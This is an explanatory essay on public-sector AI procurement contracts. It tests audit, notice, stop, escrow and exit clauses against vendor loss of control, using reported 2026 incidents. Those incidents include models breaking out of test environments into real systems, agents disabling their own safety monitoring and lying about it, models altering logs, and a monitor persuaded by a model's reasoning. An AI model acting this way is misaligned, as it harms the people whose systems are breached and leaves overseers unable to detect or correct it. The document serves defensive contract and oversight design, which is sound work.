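Withheld fees, cure notices and damages put pressure on a vendor to keep promises it is able to keep. They do little if the vendor doesn't know that anything is wrong or can't do anything about it. A vendor will keep a promise to report, stop or hand over a system only if it knows about the problem, is able to act and is willing to.

Contract terms mostly work by making a vendor willing to comply. A vendor that fears bad publicity will still report an incident if the consequences of silence would be worse. But a vendor that has lost control can no longer reliably know, direct or stop what its system does, and no penalty can restore the missing knowledge or ability afterwards. At best, the threat of a penalty makes the vendor more careful beforehand.

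### Four cases

In the simplest case, the vendor has gone out of business. Its former engineers may know what is wrong with the system, but nobody is paying them to repair it.

In another case, an intruder controls the vendor's systems. The vendor may not notice at first, and when it does, the intruder may be able to reverse the vendor's commands or read its messages to customers.

A model can also act against its instructions without the vendor's monitoring detecting it. In that case, the vendor could halt the model within minutes if it knew about the problem.

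A model can also act on computers that the vendor does not run, as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare breach. The vendor can stop its model, but it cannot inspect or repair those computers, and its contracts with customers might not mention them.

The table tests the five clauses against these cases for a vendor-hosted system.

| Clause | Vendor has collapsed | Intruder controls its systems | Model misbehaves and monitoring misses it | Model acts on outside systems |
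|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Covers only records the buyer already holds | Weak, because the intruder may have changed the logs | Useful if the auditor has reliable logs and can test the system | Usually covers only the service the buyer bought |
| Incident notification | Nobody is left to send a notice | Late if the intruder stays hidden | Fails until somebody detects the problem | Fails unless the contract covers all the developer's models |
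| Stop clause | The buyer can cut its own connections | Works at the buyer's end, but the vendor's confirmation is unreliable | Works once the buyer suspects a fault | Stops only the buyer's copy |
| Termination assistance | Only earlier exports help | May carry over compromised material | Moves the records, including the wrong ones | Lets the buyer leave, but the model keeps running |
| Escrow | Works if the deposit is complete | Works if the deposit is older than the intrusion | Hands over the same faulty model | No effect on other copies |

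Escrow does best in the first column because lawyers designed it for insolvency. The other columns are harder to judge, and most of the evidence for them comes from the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

### Notice without detection

During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models broke into the real systems of several organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left an outside evaluation company's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that one model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed within about an hour.

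Anthropic found these incidents only when it searched for them, after OpenAI had disclosed a more serious one. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The time between an incident and its discovery varied widely.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August | 6 months |
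| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | April | 24 July | 85 days |
| OpenAI model spends money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | 67 days |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |

Anthropic identified its first three cases on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them three days later. A 72-hour notification clause would have required roughly what the company did anyway, and would have made almost no difference to an organisation that an AI model had entered in April.

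The victims did not reliably detect the intrusions either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, but Hugging Face publicly disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Someone at a vendor may also know of a problem without telling the people who handle incidents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet in ways the company had not allowed. The managers who responded to a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant the team's finding was, and the tests resumed after repairs. A buyer can reduce this risk with a clause that starts the notice period when any vendor employee has grounds for suspicion, which gives the vendor a reason to pass warnings on quickly.

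By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

Most of these models were in training or testing, often with reduced safeguards, rather than doing the sort of work a public buyer would give them. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or services. It later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic also considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The gaps in the table are therefore poor evidence of how often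 a benefits tool will misbehave, but much better evidence of how long a capable developer can fail to notice misbehaviour.

Two cases from October involved agents doing routine programming inside OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent making a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch them off, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's monitoring and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

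OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an instruction too zealously, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The effect matters more to a public buyer than the cause. If an agent switches off the alarm, the alarm detects nothing that the vendor would have a duty to report.

In October, the non-profit evaluator METR also reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

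### Alerts from the vendor

Customers can now receive some of a developer's own warnings. OpenAI offers a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions, sends alerts and sometimes stops a conversation. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, explains that the review runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the alert arrives, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action. It also says that a message that the system has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped.

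Whether a system has monitoring and automatic stops depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Some connections have both, some have only monitoring, and one common type has neither. An agency that buys through a consultancy would not normally know which type it has. Alerts go to whoever has set up the project to receive them, which may be the consultancy. The contract should therefore name the type of connection and require the consultancy to send every alert to the agency's duty officer immediately.

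If a customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain none of its data, an alert may not include the reason it was sent. An agency with sensitive files may sensibly choose that arrangement, but it then needs its own record of what the agent did. OpenAI says its alerts are not a complete audit history in any case, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

### Audits with unreliable records

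An audit based on a vendor's logs is reliable only if the logs are accurate. Shepparton News reports that OpenAI found some models had tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged software service in July, it erased the messages its agents had left there before it understood what they showed. A contract can require the vendor to copy an affected system before rebuilding it, unless the delay would let serious harm continue.

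An agent's own account is even weaker evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. METR collected these cases because they were bad, so the proportion does not show how often agents deceive people. The cases do suggest that an auditor should never close an inquiry because the system denies having done something.

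A model's recorded reasoning is useful evidence, but it can mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors on its three July cases. One type, which reads transcripts afterwards, caught two of them but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's argument that the setting was a simulation and nobody could be harmed. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably. OpenAI had a better result with reasoning records. It found that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor should use records of both reasoning and actions, but give more weight to the actions.

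There is also too much material for any ordinary audit. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the January incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and software selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. A person who spent one minute on each of those and worked 1,700 hours a year would need about 90 years. The auditor will have to rely on software, and the buyer should ask whether the vendor's model is checking itself.

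Outside scrutiny still helped. While assembling material for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found the transcripts that its own search had missed. METR's initial agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives it access to transcripts and staff. A public buyer that has budgeted for a two-day annual audit should not expect the same depth after a serious incident.

A vendor's conclusions can change as well as the evidence. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration and said that its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. It said they had pursued their task recklessly and shown biased reasoning by interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the outside world look more real, the model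 kept attacking until it had unambiguous evidence that the world was real. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

If a contract closed an incident with the vendor's first report, a customer would have received the July explanation and probably a promise to fix some network settings. The contract should require the vendor to send a corrected report whenever its understanding of the cause changes.

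### Stopping one copy and restoring another

The buyer's power to cut its own connections is the most reliable safeguard in all four cases, because it does not depend on the vendor's systems. A stop carried out by the vendor is less certain. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, and an administrator can usually change what other users can do. OpenAI regained control and started stopping the test runs on 19 July, but an agency would be unwise to trust a "stopped" message from systems that an intruder or an agent might control.

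Stopping the buyer's copy leaves every other copy running. A developer may serve thousands of customers with the same model and run unreleased versions internally, and it will not shut them all down at one city's request. A large government customer could reasonably ask the developer to review all its copies after a serious fault and report what it decided.

Escrow has the opposite problem, because it preserves a version that the buyer may no longer want. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An escrow agent holding Mythos 5 would have released the most reckless of the three, and the deposit would have passed every technical check that it was complete and genuine. The release terms should let the buyer take the latest version that has passed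 its safety tests, along with the test results.

An intruder can tamper with a deposit before it reaches the escrow agent. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. About 18,000 customers received the updates, which carried the company's genuine digital signature. Months passed before the security company FireEye, itself a customer, discovered the attack. An escrow agent would have received the same malicious code. A buyer should therefore ask the agent to keep several older deposits. If the agent receives one each month and the intruder arrived 70 days ago, the latest two are suspect and the third may be too.

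Exit help carries the same risk into the replacement system. After an intrusion, the agency should treat the old vendor's code, prompts and connection settings as suspect, issue new credentials and rebuild from its own originals where it can. Ordinary data can also contain undetected errors. If a fault has produced 1,960 wrong decisions and the agency trains the new model on its recent decisions, the model will learn some of the old mistakes.

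### Willingness under uncertainty

A vendor that knows what has happened may still hesitate to disclose it. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company acknowledged that they had used wiki sites as message boards. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that the company thought the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such behaviour.

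The complaint is partly fair, because a developer that runs millions of tests cannot report every odd action, and premature publicity can help attackers. But a contract can supply the missing standard for one customer by listing the events that require notice. The vendor then cannot plausibly claim it was unsure whether to report them.

Anthropic's conduct is evidence that a vendor can be willing to investigate and disclose incidents without a contract requiring it. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had reported, told the organisations it could reach and later published a correction that made its model look worse. But it did so during a period of intense public attention, which a buyer cannot count on.

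### Whether loss of control excuses the vendor

Commercial contracts often excuse a company when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. Lawyers call this force majeure, and American procurement clauses usually call it excusable delay. Under the standard American terms for commercial purchases, a contractor is liable for default unless the cause was beyond its reasonable control and was not due to its fault or negligence. It must also notify the contracting officer in writing as soon as reasonably possible.

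*52.249-14 Excusable Delays*, a clause for cost-reimbursement and labour-hour contracts, applies a similar test. The copy in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* lists nine groups of examples, including floods, epidemics, strikes and acts of "the public enemy". The list doesn't mention cyberattacks or software failures, but it only gives examples, so a vendor could still argue that a cyberattack qualifies.

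English law has no general rule of force majeure, so the supplier's excuse depends on the contract. Common versions of the Crown Commercial Service's Core Terms exclude events the supplier could have avoided with reasonable precautions, and failures caused by lack of funds. The separate doctrine of frustration ends a contract when an event makes performance impossible or radically different, but a company cannot rely on an event it caused itself.

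A vendor that has run out of money will seldom have an excuse under either system, although a claim against it may be worth little. A vendor's strongest excuse is that someone broke into its systems. It could plausibly deny fault if it had kept up good security and a hostile state had used an unknown flaw, but not if it had ignored a published flaw for a year.

The argument is weaker when the vendor's own model caused the failure. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The case involved a small sum and does not bind courts elsewhere, but a developer would face similar scepticism if it described its model as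 an outside force.

Misalignment can happen to a careful company, because nobody yet knows how to prevent it completely, and this is the developer's best defence. But a company that knows about the risk and connects the model anyway has chosen how much containment to use. Both developers have also published explanations that would make it harder for them to deny fault. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections and monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI wrote that it already had monitors for models' reasoning but had not run them on the tests concerned.

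Vendors will publish less candidly if they expect buyers to use what they publish against them. A buyer could agree that a prompt incident report is not in itself an admission of liability, while keeping the right to rely on the underlying facts. The buyer would give up a little evidence but would be more likely to receive a useful report.

A prime contractor will point out that it never controlled the developer's model. Under the US Postal Service's clause *5-8.11 Excusable Delays*, a subcontractor's default excuses the prime contractor only if neither company was at fault. Even then, the excuse fails if the prime contractor could have obtained the service elsewhere in time. A consultancy that could have switched to a competing model within a week would therefore struggle to use its developer's failure to excuse a three-month delay.

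The parties can settle most of this in advance. Their contract can treat anything the vendor's models do as the vendor's own act, whether or not anyone instructed them. It can excuse the vendor for an intrusion only if the agreed security measures were in place. It should keep the duties to notify, preserve logs and revoke access in force for as long as the vendor can perform them. It should also let the buyer stop paying, hire someone else during the interruption and terminate without charge after, for example, ten working days.

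A vendor could fairly ask for one exception. If the agency gave an agent unlimited authority to close case files against the vendor's advice, the agency should bear part of the loss. This exception also gives the agency a reason to set permissions carefully, since only the agency controls them.

### Safeguards the buyer holds

Assigning the risk decides who pays. To keep control when the vendor has lost it, the agency needs safeguards that it can operate alone.

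| Safeguard | What to require before launch | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent works only through accounts the agency issues and can revoke | Staff time to set and review permissions | The agent misuses access it needs, or finds other credentials |
| Network limits | The agent can reach only listed addresses | Slower changes and fewer functions | Wrong settings or unknown software flaws |
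| Fixed version | The agency approves changes to the model, prompts, filters and tools | Repeated testing, and hosting for old versions | The approved version is itself faulty |
| The buyer's own logs | Each action goes at once to storage that neither the vendor nor the agent can alter | People to read the logs | Nobody looks, or the action happens elsewhere |
| Second supplier | A tested system from another developer | A second contract and regular use | Both suppliers share a host or a fault |
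| Manual fallback | Trained staff with forms and access to files | Salaries and practice | Backlogs, and skills that fade |

Credentials work best with automatic limits on what each account can do. The agent that closed 400 files instead of drafting reminders had permission to close them, so a password check would not have stopped it. A rule in the agency's own database requiring a manager's approval for more than 30 closures a day would have stopped it at 30, even if nobody had detected a fault or understood the model.

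Anthropic's new rules for companies that test its models are a useful starting point for network limits. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends no internet access by default, with a connection only to the model and the access keys kept outside the test environment. It also recommends that testers check the settings before every evaluation and have a monitor end any run that leaves its permitted scope. An agency's agent will need more connections than a test does, but the agency can list them and forbid all others.

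The 2026 incidents also show how these limits fail. Anthropic's test environment was open by mistake, and OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to escape theirs. In its August account, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. An agency should assume that its network limits will eventually fail and set up a separate alarm to alert it when they do.

Fixing the version of an AI system protects the agency from a bad update only if it fixes every part the vendor can change. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind on the main program, but that setting did not apply to the smaller content updates, one of which caused the crash. An agency could be exposed in the same way if it fixes the model but lets the vendor freely change the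 filters or search tools. An agency that fixes versions also needs a fast way to approve urgent security fixes.

A buyer can use its own logs to find a problem before the vendor does. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual access to its email, which Microsoft hosted, and alerted the company. The intruders, linked to China, had been using a stolen Microsoft signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, criticised Microsoft in 2024 for failing to detect the compromise itself. The department could see the activity because it had paid for more detailed logs, which many other customers lacked. An AI buyer should get similarly detailed logs in the basic price.

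The first warning will often be ambiguous, so the agency should decide in advance how long the system may keep running while staff check it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agency could give its duty officer the same rule. A system that makes 2,000 decisions, spread evenly over an eight-hour day, would then make at most 125 before the officer paused it.

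### What the safeguards cost

A contract can make these safeguards a condition of launch. The agency accepts the system and makes the first full payment only after it has tested them by revoking the agent's credentials, trying a forbidden connection, restoring the previous version and working by hand for half a day. At that stage, the vendor still wants the sale and can change the design cheaply. After launch, the vendor may find that its product works only with the broad permissions it had during the pilot.

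Some of the safeguards are cheap. If each of 2,000 daily decisions produces one megabyte of records, a year of logs takes up 730 GB, which costs less than $200 a year to store at two cents per gigabyte a month. Sending 5% of claims to a second supplier might add about $2,500 a month to a $50,000 service, plus the cost of connecting it. This keeps the second system in working order and lets the agency compare how the two treat similar claims.

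Human review takes far more resources. If an official spends one minute approving each of the 2,000 decisions, the checks take more than 33 hours a day, which is the work of nearly five full-time staff. Officials who approve hundreds of routine cases may also stop reading them. It would be better to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as ending a benefit. If there are 50 of those a day and each gets six minutes, the official has time to open the file and the work takes five hours.

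A large manual reserve is hard to justify. If each caseworker can decide 20 claims a day, the agency's present capacity of 400 requires 20 people. Hiring another 20 at $70,000 each would cost $1.4 million a year and cut the backlog after a five-day stoppage from 8,000 claims to 6,000. Training 20 employees from other departments for five days a year, at $300 a day each, would cost $30,000. They would be slower, but available for the urgent cases.

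The disruption to developers is larger and harder for a buyer to influence. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, in an effort that began before the July incidents. After the incidents, it paused higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. No single agency could obtain these measures through a contract, but an agency can ask what the developer has changed and accept that new models may arrive later as a result.

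### Failures the buyer cannot contain

The six safeguards can fail together if they share a weakness. If an agency's logs, second supplier and staff login system all rely on the same cloud company as its main vendor, the agency could lose all of them to one intruder. At least one copy of the logs and one way to cut the connection should be outside that company's systems.

A replacement model from a second developer may also have faults similar to the original's. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models in broadly similar ways, and both found models that pursued a task far beyond its limits. Switching from one to the other is still useful because the two are unlikely to fail on the same day.

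Subtle errors can pass through every safeguard in the table. A model that wrongly refuses 4% of claims uses the right account, contacts only permitted addresses and produces tidy logs. Staff will find the errors only by rechecking a sample of decisions, and the fallback is useful only after they find them.

Safeguards on the agency's service also don't control the developer's other models. An agency could cancel its contract with OpenAI, revoke every credential and run its own open-weight system, and an OpenAI research agent could still reach one of its public websites. The agency would then need the defences it uses against human hackers: quick security fixes, little sensitive data on public servers and staff who read the alerts. Only the developer, or a government with legal power over it, could shut down the agent itself.
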